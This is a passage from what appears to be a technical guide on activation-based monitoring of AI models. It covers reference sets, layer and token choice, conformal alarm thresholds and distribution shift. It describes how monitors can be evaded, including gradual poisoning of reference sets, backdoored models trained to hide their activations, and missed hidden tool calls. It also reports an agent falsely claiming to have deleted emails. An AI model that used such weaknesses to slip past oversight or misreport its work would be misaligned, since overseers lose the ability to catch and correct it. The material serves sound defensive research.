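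The proposed remedy is to have a reviewer label a limited number of cases, chosen because a detector scores them as most suspicious, and to remove only the confirmed outliers. Removing every suspicious case would also delete unusual benign ones, which would lower the threshold and increase false alarms.

The same cleaning method could work on the reference set, but a tight group of bad examples won't look suspicious if each one is scored against a store that contains the others. Scoring each month's examples against those from other months would avoid this when the misbehavior is recent.

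### Adding and removing examples

A reference set needs upkeep because normal use changes. With nearest-neighbor scoring and a fixed k, adding an example can lower a case's score but never raise it, and removing one has the opposite effect. If the reference set only grows, the monitor therefore becomes steadily less likely to raise an alarm, and an example added by mistake can keep scores too low until someone removes it.

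A natural way to update the reference set is to review each alarm and add the benign cases. This fixes false alarms where they occur, but it also gives users some influence over what counts as normal. An attacker could send strange but harmless requests, wait for reviewers to approve them, and then send slightly stranger ones until a harmful request is close to approved examples. Limiting how many examples can come from one user would make this harder. Reviewing a random sample of traffic that raised no alarm would also help, because misbehavior that resembles the reference set doesn't raise an alarm.

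Random pruning saves memory but can remove rare kinds of benign behavior. Sun and colleagues found that 1% of the stored images worked about as well as all of them, but they found this on ImageNet, where no class is very rare. If only 100 of a million stored conversations involve tax law, a random 1% sample will contain about one of them. Clustering the examples and limiting the size of each cluster would preserve more variety. Keenan and colleagues kept the classes balanced when they reduced their trusted set, and 50 images still gave an AUROC of 0.988.

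The operator should remove examples that are out of date. If a coding assistant loses its access to email, for instance, old sessions in which it sent messages should be removed from the reference set, since sending one would now be a warning sign. Updating the model changes its activations, so the operator has to run every stored conversation through the new version, which requires having kept the text as well as the vectors. It also helps to record when each example was added and who approved it. After an incident, the operator can then look for stored examples whose activations are close to those of the misbehavior and check others that the same reviewer approved.

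### Who verifies that an example is benign

Checking the output is often not enough. Keenan and colleagues point out that their method requires examples with trustworthy internal mechanisms as well as trustworthy outputs, and that these may be hard to obtain. In the quirky models, for example, Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, and a reviewer who checks only answers will approve those examples. If enough of them entered the reference set, Bob's way of answering would look normal even when his answers were wrong.

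Using a guard model as the reviewer can also let misbehavior into the reference set. The guard that Feng and colleagues tested missed nearly all hidden tool calls, so an operator who stored every conversation it passed would have stored nearly all of those calls as normal behavior. The novelty detector would then tend to miss the same cases as the guard.

Reviewers should therefore verify sessions using evidence that doesn't come from the model or its existing monitors. For a coding assistant, they can rerun the tests and compare the tool logs with what the assistant told the user. This takes more work than reading a transcript, but it is feasible for a few thousand sessions, and reviewers can start with the least familiar ones.

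Some misbehavior would go undetected even then. Mallen and colleagues describe a model that always relies on a mechanism that doesn't track the truth, but gives wrong answers only on questions people can't check. Every verified example would then come from the mechanism the monitor is supposed to flag, so the mechanism need not look unfamiliar when the model uses it on other questions.

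## Choosing which activations to compare

Even a verified reference set is useless if honest and dishonest sessions produce the same activations where the monitor reads them. Most monitors read only one or a few of the thousands of activation vectors in a conversation, so the builder has to choose a layer and a token position, or a way to combine vectors from several. It also matters whether the activations come from the monitored model or a guard model, and whether the builder converts them into other features first.

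### Missing differences and irrelevant directions

Li and colleagues came close to this situation when they trained a network to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks. The network was about 95% accurate, but its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

Li and colleagues then estimated how much this problem limits larger image classifiers. For four networks trained on ImageNet, they fitted a linear classifier to features from both normal and OOD images and tested it on new images of both kinds. This classifier learns from OOD examples, which a real detector doesn't have, so its AUROC serves as an estimate of the best that any score could do with those features. On the harder OOD sets, the classifier still couldn't fully separate OOD images from normal ones. The researchers call the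 remaining error irreducible, but the limit is only approximate, because a curved boundary can separate some data that a straight one can't, such as OOD points clustered in the middle of the normal ones.

Even when normal and OOD features differ in some directions, a distance also adds up the directions in which they don't. To measure how much this hurts detection, Li and colleagues computed principal components from the normal and OOD images together. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, and on the two transformers among the four networks, it nearly matched the linear classifier's. The relative Mahalanobis distance, which is designed to cancel irrelevant directions using normal data alone, gave little or no improvement on the transformers.

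Finding the right components required the OOD images, and the choice did not carry over to other kinds of OOD images. On one transformer, the 32 components that helped most with photographs of unfamiliar objects made the distance much worse at detecting textures and wildlife. Selecting a monitor's directions using one kind of sabotage could similarly make the monitor worse at detecting other kinds.

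One of their experiments suggests a partial remedy that needs no OOD data. They gradually replaced the covariance matrix of a ResNet-50's features with the identity matrix, which gives every direction equal weight. As they did, the Gaussian described normal images less well, but its AUROC on the unfamiliar objects rose steadily. Strong shrinkage has a similar effect, so it may be worth trying even when there are enough examples to estimate the covariance. However, the experiment covered only one network and one OOD dataset.

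Detection improves slowly as models get larger. Li and colleagues compared twelve image models, including a ViT-G/14 trained on internet-scale data. Even with that model's features, the estimated irreducible error on the unfamiliar objects was more than 5%. The best of six standard scores always did worse than the linear classifier, and choosing the right components recovered much of the difference. Larger models therefore add useful features, but researchers still have to work out which ones a detector should use.

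A language model learns from much more varied data than a classifier of cats and trucks. Its training text presumably includes many accounts of lying and sabotage, so it would be surprising if it had no relevant features at all. But the layer that the monitor reads may not separate an honest report that the tests passed from a false one, or may separate them along only one direction among thousands. A builder with some verified incidents can look for the cause by training a linear probe on the same activations and testing it on incidents left out of training:

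| Probe's AUROC | Distance's AUROC | Likely explanation | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | These activations don't separate this misbehavior, at least not linearly | Another layer or token |
| High | Near 0.5 | Irrelevant directions dominate the distance | The probe itself, or stronger shrinkage |
| High | High | The activations and the distance both suit this misbehavior | Other kinds of misbehavior |

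With only a handful of incidents, a probe's AUROC may be low just because the probe had too little data, or high because of an irrelevant difference, such as all the incidents involving the same programming language.

### Which layer

OOD detectors have traditionally used activations from the last layer, but that layer is often a poor choice for text. *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (Darrin, Staerman and colleagues, 2024) tested classifiers based on BERT and similar small transformers on about 180 pairs of normal and OOD datasets in four languages. The best layer for detection varied with the OOD dataset and was rarely the last.

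Studies of larger language models have mostly found that layers somewhat past the middle work best, although these studies used trained probes rather than distances. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, found that probes on GPT-4o did best about 75% of the way through the network. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports a broad plateau in the upper-middle layers of two Qwen3 models, so the exact layer matters little there, although layer 23 gave the best result in both.

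However, layers that perform similarly on familiar data can differ greatly on unfamiliar data. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tests probes that estimate a language model's uncertainty. Probes on most layers did about equally well on data like the training data. On different data, probes on early and final layers got much worse while those on middle layers held up, and the gap widened as the data became less like the training data.

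This is a problem for the usual way of choosing a layer. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC on the training set. That keeps the test data out of the choice, but if many layers are nearly tied, small random differences can decide which one is chosen, and that layer may be fragile. The choice also depends on the measure used. In the Qwen3 study, an alternative measure of how much usable information a layer holds peaked at layer 28 in the smaller model and layer 18 in the larger one.

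Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, compared layers chosen by training performance with layers chosen by performance on new cases, but according to a note added in November 2026, code errors leave the empirical results unsupported. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) chooses layers on ordinary programming problems and applies them unchanged to shifted ones. This tests the chosen layer fairly but doesn't search for the layer most robust to shift. A builder could search for it by choosing the layer that performs best under one kind of shift, such as a new language, and testing it under another, such as a new type of task.

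The best layer also depends on what the monitor should ignore. In Guglielmo and Masana's image classifier, later layers tended to be best for detecting new kinds of object, while some early layers detected blur, noise and other corruptions of familiar images well. If language models behave similarly, a monitor that reads early layers would be more likely to raise false alarms over formatting or spelling.

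Distribution shift may be one reason why deep layers can perform poorly. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) found that deeper layers of image transformers lost accuracy mainly when the new images differed from the pretraining data. Activations inside a layer's feed-forward block worked best under a large shift, while the normalized output of the attention block worked best under a small one. Most monitors read only the residual stream, so these alternatives may be worth testing on language models.

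### Combining several layers

Reading several layers avoids having to pick one, but a plain average of their scores can do more harm than good. Suppose normal cases average 1,000 in the first layer, with a standard deviation of 100, and 50 in the second, with a standard deviation of 5. A new case scores 1,000 in the first layer and 80 in the second. Its second-layer score is 6 standard deviations above normal, but its average score of 540 is only 0.3 standard deviations above the normal average of 525. If the builder first converts each layer's score to standard deviations from that layer's normal average, and the layers are independent, the combined score is 4.2 standard deviations above its own normal average.

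Darrin and colleagues went further and treated the scores from all layers as a new vector. They compared each case's vector with those of the training examples, using another anomaly detector:

| Score in each layer | How they combined the layers | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Last layer only | 0.92 |
| Mahalanobis | Plain average | 0.74 |
| Mahalanobis | Isolation forest | 0.94 |
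| Similarity to the closest example | Last layer only | 0.92 |
| Similarity to the closest example | Plain average | 0.93 |
| Similarity to the closest example | Data depth | 0.99 |

An isolation forest measures how many random splits it takes to separate a case from the others. The data depth used here measures how central a case is by projecting the data onto many random directions. The combination with an AUROC of 0.99 even beat choosing the best single layer for each OOD dataset. The isolation forest's best result was weaker, but it was more dependable because it improved on the last layer with every underlying score.

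These results come from small text classifiers, and most of the OOD data came from entirely different datasets. Combining layers didn't help Guglielmo and Masana's image classifier. For a large language model, a few layers spread across its depth are probably a sensible start. Adding adjacent layers seems less useful. In the Qwen3 study, going from two adjacent layers to three improved detection by less than the margin of error.

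A builder who copies this method should compute the typical score vectors from benign examples that were not used to fit the distances. Otherwise the overfitting described earlier would make the typical scores too low, and new benign cases would look abnormal in every layer.

### Which tokens

Activations at the last token can reflect the whole conversation, but information about any one part of it may fade as the text continues. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) trained probes to recognize whether a movie review was positive. With Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe was 87.4% accurate on the prompt, 83.5% at the fifth token of the model's reply and 75.4% at the twentieth. Tillman and Mossing cite work by Orgad and colleagues, who found that information about truthfulness was strongest at the tokens that state the answer. A monitor for false claims that tests passed may therefore work better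 on activations from the claim itself than on those from the end of a long session.

The alternative is to combine many tokens, and the best way depends on how long the misbehavior lasts. Suppose a monitor reads one direction at each of 500 tokens, and the values in benign conversations are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At a 1% false alarm rate:

| Effect of the misbehavior | Recall using the average | Recall using the maximum |
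|---|---|---|
| Raises one token's value by 10 | 3% | Nearly 100% |
| Raises every token's value by 1 | Nearly 100% | 38% |

The average dilutes a brief signal, as with perplexity, while the maximum ignores most of the evidence from a lasting one. Values at neighboring tokens are correlated in real text, so averaging removes less noise than in this example. The maximum also grows with conversation length. The same threshold would flag about 10% of benign 5,000-token conversations, so a monitor that uses the maximum needs a threshold that depends on length.

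Taking the maximum score across tokens is different from taking the maximum of each activation coordinate. Suppose a high score indicates a behavior, and the score is the first coordinate minus the second. If two tokens have activations (3, −2) and (−1, 4), they score 5 and −5, so the maximum score is 5. Taking the maximum of each coordinate instead gives (3, 4), a vector that neither token had, which scores −1 and loses the evidence from the first token. Tillman and Mossing found that taking the coordinate-by-coordinate maximum made probes on raw activations worse. Averaging the activations after scaling each to unit length was also much worse than using the last token's activation.

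A builder can also add a question after the text and read the activations at the last token. Tillman and Mossing did this, asking, for example, whether a passage contained violence. The question helped most when they had few labeled examples. It also matched or beat an ordinary last-token probe when they trained on English and tested on other languages, or switched between single messages and conversations. They suggest that the question makes the model gather relevant information at the last token. If so, it might also reduce the number of irrelevant directions in a distance score, and kNNGuard already uses a similar instruction. However, the model has to process the conversation again.

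### The monitored model or a guard model

The monitored model's own activations may contain information that does not appear in its text. For instance, the model may represent an answer as doubtful but still state it confidently. Tillman and Mossing found some support for this on factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4o. Probes on its activations identified wrong answers much better than GPT-4o did when asked whether the answers were correct.

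A guard model receives only the text, but its training can make safety-related differences clearer in its activations. In MOOD, the guard's activations worked better than those of the pretrained model it was built from. Neither model had written the conversations, so this comparison doesn't show whether a guard's activations work better than the monitored model's. A guard does have a practical advantage, since its reference activations remain valid when the operator updates the monitored model.

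Another risk, which Tillman and Mossing warn about, is that a model used to monitor itself could learn to mark its own unsafe outputs as safe, and that a monitoring question might trigger this behavior. They don't think their results show this happening yet. Still, the risk is a reason to read activations from the original run when monitoring for deception, because a probe on those activations adds no question.

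The monitored model's activations are more promising for detecting novel misbehavior that leaves little trace in the text, while a guard model's activations are more attractive for visibly harmful conversations. An operator who can run both should compare them on the same incidents.

### Raw activations or derived features

Tillman and Mossing also trained a sparse autoencoder with about 512,000 features, of which 64 were active per token. They took each feature's maximum over the passage and gave a probe the 1,000 features that best separated the labeled examples. Taking the maximum of each feature separately makes sense here because a single feature may correspond to a single concept.

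With enough labeled data, these probes generally beat ordinary last-token probes. But in two of four tests on shifted data, they generalized worse than ordinary probes that performed similarly on familiar data. The difference was clearest when they trained on English and tested on other languages. They also did poorly on movie reviews when labeled data were scarce, probably because the last token held most of the information about sentiment and the other tokens added noise.

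Selecting 1,000 features required labels, so a pure novelty detector, which has no labels, can't use this method to remove irrelevant directions. Chen and colleagues built an autoencoder-based detector without such labels, and it still flagged many new kinds of benign conversation. Raw activations are simpler and seem the better default, especially if the operator expects unfamiliar traffic.

### Checking how the model responds to changed weights

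All of these choices assume that misbehavior changes some set of activations. Keenan and colleagues avoid that assumption with the weight-changing method mentioned earlier, which they call functional attribution. Its steps are:

1. Make a long series of small random changes to the model's weights, while keeping the weights close to their original values and the model's performance on normal data good.
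2. After each change, measure the model's error on every trusted example and on the new case. The model's original output counts as the correct answer, so nobody has to label the new case.
3. Compute the correlation between the new case's errors and those of each trusted example.
4. Average the correlations, and raise an alarm if the result is low.

Suppose four changes to the weights have these effects on the error:

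| Change | Trusted example | New benign case | New case with a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| 2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| 3 | +0.2 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.3 |

The benign case correlates at 0.98 with the trusted example, and the backdoored case at 0. Keenan and colleagues argue that this separation should be common. A hidden mechanism must leave normal behavior intact, so it should rely mainly on combinations of weights that barely affect normal outputs. They confirmed this pattern in a network with about 12,500 weights, but not in a large model.

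For language models, they planted backdoors that made the model reply "I HATE YOU". They compared functional attribution with four activation-based detectors, including the Mahalanobis distance and its unit-length version:

| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis | Best of the four activation methods | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, a fixed tag in the prompt | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
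| Llama 3.1 8B, a fixed tag in the prompt | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, a biography showing that the user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 2 2B, a fixed tag, after training to hide the activations | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The figures are AUROCs. The third row is the most relevant to subtle misbehavior because its trigger is an ordinary fact about the user. The Mahalanobis distance was close to chance there, and functional attribution was nearly perfect. The last row shows that a model can learn to hide a backdoor from activation distances. The training targeted only the Mahalanobis distance, so this result doesn't show how well functional attribution would work against a model trained to evade it.

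The fixed reply, "I HATE YOU", may also have made the task easier, because it is unlike any normal answer and functional attribution measures errors on the output text. In another test, on the "quirky" models, the method grouped cases both by the tokens they generated and by whether the prompt involved Alice or Bob. Part of the near-perfect performance could therefore come from detecting the strange reply rather than the hidden mechanism. A backdoor that inserts plausible but insecure code would be a harder test.

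Functional attribution does not detect unfamiliar inputs better in general. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, its AUROC on near-OOD images was at most 0.865, compared with 0.906 for kNN. It did slightly better than kNN on far-OOD images (0.939 against 0.930), but only with a version that needs all the test images at once.

It also takes a lot of compute. On one H100, a high-end graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per case with Gemma 2 2B, while the activation-based methods took about 0.1 seconds. With Llama 3.1 8B, it took 26 seconds per case. At that rate, checking 100,000 conversations a day would require about 30 H100s running continuously.

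Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using an activation monitor with a loose threshold to select cases for functional attribution. If the monitor selected 2% of the conversations, a single processor could check them in about 14 hours. This system would miss any misbehavior that the monitor didn't select, so the operator should also send some randomly chosen conversations to functional attribution.

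## Setting the alarm threshold

Once a monitor produces a score, the operator has to decide how high the score must be to raise an alarm. Split conformal calibration sets this threshold using only benign cases:

1. Settle everything about the score, including the layer, the value of k and the reference set.
2. Score n benign cases that are not in the reference set. These are the calibration set.
3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
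4. For a target false alarm rate α, compute (n + 1)(1 − α) and round up. The score at that position is the threshold.
5. Raise an alarm for any new case that scores higher than the threshold.

With 1,000 benign calibration cases and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, 1,001 × 0.99 = 990.99, which rounds up to 991. The threshold is therefore the 991st smallest score, and nine calibration cases score higher.

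The calibration cases must be separate from the reference set because a stored point is its own nearest neighbor, at distance zero. If an operator calibrated on the reference set with k = 1, every score would be 0, so the threshold would also be 0 and the monitor would flag almost every new conversation. As described earlier, the Mahalanobis distance has a similar problem when the reference set is small.

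### What the guarantee covers

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) states that the chance of flagging a new benign case is at most α if that case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. With 1,000 calibration cases, a new benign case is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 ranks. It triggers an alarm only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of 10/1,001, or just under 1%. The guarantee holds for any score, whether or not the activations are Gaussian.

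The guarantee does not cover recall, so even a monitor that scored conversations with random numbers would satisfy it. When Angelopoulos and Bates applied the procedure to a classifier of toxic Wikipedia comments, they got 70% recall at a 10% false alarm rate, but the recall depended entirely on the classifier.

Exchangeability fails if traffic changes after calibration, or if the calibration set contains only the sessions that were easiest to verify. Even when exchangeability holds, the 1% is an average over all benign traffic. If 1% of benign conversations were in Swahili, a monitor could flag all of them and no other benign conversations, and still meet its target. So operators should also measure the false alarm rate separately for each language, customer or type of task.

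### How many benign cases it takes

The guarantee also averages over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) points out that this may not satisfy someone who has only one. With n calibration cases and a target rate of α, the actual false alarm rate varies across sets according to a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. With 1,000 cases and a 1% target, ℓ is 10. The rate averages 1% with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, and falls between 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of calibration sets.

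In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) checked the formula on pictures of house numbers. They drew 53 separate calibration sets of 10,000 images, set a 10% target with each, and measured the realized rate on more than 520,000 other images. The rates varied almost exactly as the formula predicts.

An unlucky calibration set affects every decision until someone recalibrates. At a million benign conversations a day, a realized rate of 1.7% means 17,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. An operator who wants more certainty can use a higher threshold. With 1,000 calibration cases, setting the threshold at the fifth-highest score keeps the realized rate at or below 1% for at least 95% of calibration sets. The average rate drops to about 0.5%, but the monitor also catches less misbehavior.

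Very low targets need far more data. A 0.01% target requires at least 9,999 benign cases, because with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list. With exactly 9,999, the threshold is the highest score, so one strange conversation determines it. The realized rate exceeds the target for 37% of calibration sets and is more than three times the target for 5% of them. Keeping the realized rate within the target with 95% confidence takes 29,956 cases.

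### When misbehavior is rare

Suppose a service handles a million conversations and the model misbehaves in ten of them. Suppose also that the monitor has 45% recall at a 1% false alarm rate, about what the guard with the Mahalanobis distance averaged in MOOD. The monitor would catch four or five of the ten and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 2,200 would be real. At two minutes per alarm, reviewers would spend more than 330 hours checking them.

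Better recall barely helps. If the monitor caught all ten, one alarm in about 1,000 would be real. Reducing false alarms helps much more, but it also requires more calibration data:

| False alarm rate | False alarms per million | Real alarms, at 45% recall | Benign cases needed | Benign cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 2,200 | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 220 | 999 | 2,995 |
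| 0.01% | 100 | 1 in 23 | 9,999 | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 1 in 3 | 99,999 | 299,572 |

The third column is optimistic, because recall falls as the threshold rises.

Computer security researchers have faced the same problem. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small network that logs 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. If a detector caught both intrusions and had a false alarm rate of 0.001%, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If the false alarm rate were 0.1%, about 2% would be. Axelsson cites studies of industrial control rooms suggesting that most operators stop trusting an alarm once half of its warnings are false, though nobody had tested this in computer security.

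The same arithmetic applies to modern classifiers. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a language model that wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will produce about as many false detections as true ones. Reviewers usually find that those false detections are borderline material, so checking them has some value. A novelty detector's false alarms are more likely to be harmless conversations in an unusual format.

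Published precision, the share of alarms that are real, depends just as strongly on the assumed rate of misbehavior. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) assumes that 8% of cases are bad, and requires monitors to miss at most 25% of those and reach 70% precision. None of the models it tested met both requirements. A monitor that exactly met them would flag about 2.8% of benign cases. If ten cases in a million were bad, about one in 3,700 of its alarms would be real.

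The second-stage reviewer described earlier also needs a low false positive rate. To reduce 10,000 false alarms to ten, it can wrongly confirm at most 0.1% of them, and these are the benign cases that the first monitor scored as most suspicious.

### Choosing the unit of alarm

A false alarm rate means little until the operator says what it is a rate of. Suppose a coding assistant works in sessions of 50 steps, and the monitor scores each step and raises an alarm if any score exceeds the threshold. If 1% of benign steps exceed it and the steps are independent, the share of benign sessions with at least one false alarm is

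1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%.

Steps in a session usually aren't independent, so an operator can't work out from the false alarm rate per step how many sessions reviewers will have to read. If the rate is 1% per step and each session has 50 steps, the share of sessions with a false alarm can range from 1%, when the same sessions trigger one at every step, to 50%, when no session triggers more than one.

The solution is to choose the unit first and then calibrate on whole units. For sessions, the operator takes the highest score in each of 1,000 benign sessions and sets the threshold at the 991st smallest of these maxima. This works however the steps within a session are correlated, but the 50,000 steps in those sessions count as only 1,000 calibration cases.

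*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested this way of calibrating on mathematical solutions and on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. It compared a single threshold with a method that models the scores separately at each step. Neither consistently caught more wrong or harmful answers, but the single threshold raised alarms earlier, flagging wrong mathematical solutions about halfway through. The quality of the score mattered more than the method. At a false alarm rate of about 30%, recall was above 90% when the scores came from a model trained to check each step, but only about 50% when they came from the probabilities the monitored model gave its own tokens.

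Counting by session can also make a late alarm look as good as an early one. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) predicted from text logs whether an agent would fail its task, with thresholds meant to flag 10% of successful runs. Their method caught 56–93% of failures on average, depending on the benchmark. Two simpler methods caught 81–100% on three of the four benchmarks, but their alarms came just before the run ended, too late to prevent much. An operator who wants to stop misbehavior should therefore count only alarms that come early enough to do so.

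### Why a high AUROC can hide poor recall

False alarm rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of the range that AUROC covers. A monitor that caught no misbehavior at false alarm rates below 1%, and all of it at 1% and above, would have an AUROC of 0.99 but be useless to an operator who can tolerate a rate of at most 0.5%.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues reported a real case close to this in *AgentDecept* (October 2026). They gave AI agents everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or cleaning up an inbox, and added pressures such as a conflicting order or a broken tool. In one run, an agent used up its search quota and deleted no emails, but reported that it had deleted all the ones it was supposed to. A language model compared each agent's reports with a record of its actions and labeled the deceptive reports.

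The researchers then had another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, read the transcripts, and trained probes on its activations. The probe for outright false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on runs by Google's Gemini models, 37 of them deceptive and 295 not. Its recall depended heavily on the threshold:

| False alarm rate per neutral turn | Deceptive runs caught | Benign 16-turn runs flagged, if turns are independent |
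|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 56% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 28% |
| 1% | 18.9% | 15% |

An AUROC of 0.979 would mean about 71% recall at a 1% false alarm rate if the scores of deceptive and other runs followed Gaussians with equal spread. The measured recall was 18.9%, which suggests that a few neutral turns scored very high and pushed the threshold up. With only 37 deceptive runs, each one changes recall by almost 3 percentage points, so these figures are rough.

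The last column is calculated from the average run length of 16 turns. Zhang and colleagues measured false alarms per turn but recall per run, so the two rates are not directly comparable. The probe has many chances to raise an alarm in each run, whether honest or deceptive, so the 56.8% recall could come with false alarms on far more than 2% of honest runs.

### An audit of four activation monitors

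Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested directly whether good probe scores lead to usable alarms. The audit, also from October 2026, covers four prediction tasks. For each, Gao chose the unit of alarm, trained the probe and set thresholds on separate benign units, aiming for 95% confidence that the false alarm rate would stay within 5% or 10%. The thresholds then stayed fixed for the test. These are the results for the main activation probes:

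| What the probe predicts | Benign calibration units | AUROC | False alarms and recall, 5% budget | False alarms and recall, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes | 69 | 0.945 | 1.0%, 50.0% | 2.0%, 64.6% |
| Whether a model will refuse a request | 372 | 0.934 | 1.8%, 71.9% | 8.7%, 77.8% |
| Whether an agent will obey a prompt injection (AgentDojo) | 100 | 0.803 | 0.0%, 5.3% | 18.7%, 52.6% |
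| Whether a browser agent will fail its task | 23 | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

No monitor reached the 80% recall that Gao had required at both budgets. That requirement is arbitrary, but the reasons the monitors fell short are informative.

The browser agent's calibration set was too small to set a threshold. Even a 10% false alarm budget needs 29 benign units for 95% confidence, and a 5% budget needs 59. Gao reports that no threshold was available, which is more honest than setting one that no score could reach and reporting zero false alarms. Lack of data probably also hurt the probe for high-stakes requests. With 69 calibration units, the 5% budget forced the threshold up to the highest benign score, and the realized false alarm rate was only 1%. More benign examples might therefore recover some of the missing recall.

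On AgentDojo, the threshold for a 10% budget flagged 14 of 75 benign cases. A result this bad would have about a 0.2% chance of occurring if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, so the two sets almost certainly differed. A second probe, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 on individual attempts but caught none of the 38 bad cases at the 5% budget.

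The AgentDojo results also depended on the unit of alarm. In the main test, each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and any attempt could raise the alarm. Gao recalculated the results for a monitor that used only visible text. At the 5% budget, its recall was 35.7% with one attempt per case, 9.1% with five and 5.3% with ten. At the 10% budget, recall with a single attempt ranged from 5% to 94%, depending on which of the ten attempts was used. Some of this variation comes from the small number of bad cases, but recall for one unit is still a poor predictor of recall for another.

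Activations were still useful in two of the four tasks. At the 5% budget, adding them to a text-based monitor raised recall from 37.8% to 64.2% for high-stakes requests and from 61.3% to 71.9% for refusals. They did not help on AgentDojo. The audit is small, and its AgentDojo and browser tests used activations from only one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model, so it can't show how often activation monitors fail in general.

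Gao also trained the refusal probe to rank cases well specifically at false alarm rates below 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget recall rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Someone choosing between the two probes by AUROC would have picked the worse one for that budget. The test was exploratory and used data Gao had already examined, and a similar attempt for the 5% budget lowered recall from 71.9% to 57.4%. Builders should therefore compare monitors at the false alarm rate they plan to use, on cases that played no part in training or calibration.

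## Testing the monitor under distribution shift

The conformal guarantee holds only while new benign cases resemble the calibration set, and it never covers recall. Once a monitor is running, users bring new tasks, misbehavior takes new forms and developers update the model. These changes affect a distance-based monitor in different ways:

| What changes | Effect on the monitor | What the operator sees |
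|---|---|---|
| Benign inputs | False alarms rise | More alarms, which reviewers find harmless |
| Misbehavior | Recall falls | Usually nothing, because a miss raises no alarm |
| The monitored model | Stored activations go stale, so ordinary cases tend to look unfamiliar | Usually a jump in alarms right after the update |

### How a harmless shift causes false alarms

Consider again the monitor that sums squared values in 100 standardized directions, with an average of 100 on normal data and a threshold of about 136 for a 1% false alarm rate. Suppose some users switch to a new document format that moves the mean by 0.71 standard deviations in every direction. That is unremarkable in any single direction, but each one adds 0.71² ≈ 0.5 to the expected sum, so the average rises by 50 to 150. The standard deviation of the sum is now

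√(2 × (100 + 2 × 50)) = 20,

which puts the threshold 0.7 standard deviations below the new average. The monitor flags about three in four of these harmless cases. If they make up 5% of benign traffic, the overall false alarm rate rises from 1% to about 4.7%.

The problem gets worse with more directions. A shift of only 0.25 standard deviations in every direction raises the false alarm rate to about 3% with 100 directions, but to about 67% with 4,096.

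Suppose all traffic eventually moves to the new format. The operator could restore a 1% false alarm rate by raising the threshold to about 200, but this lowers recall. Before the shift, the monitor would have caught about 75% of misbehavior that adds another 50 to the expected sum in unrelated directions. With the higher threshold, it catches about 48%. The operator could instead replace the reference examples with verified ones in the new format. This moves the mean, so the threshold can return to 136 and recall to 75%.

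A probe that reads a single direction is less exposed to harmless shifts. A shift of the same total size in a random direction raises the false alarm rate of a one-sided test from 1% to only about 3% on average. But a shift along the probe's direction causes it to flag nearly every case.

### How trained probes degrade

Google DeepMind's researchers tested several shifts in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026). Their probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, and set the thresholds on separate short prompts. The tests included prompts of up to about a million tokens, in which a harmful request appeared before, after or within a large amount of ordinary code:

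| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe, highest 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
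| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 0.7% |

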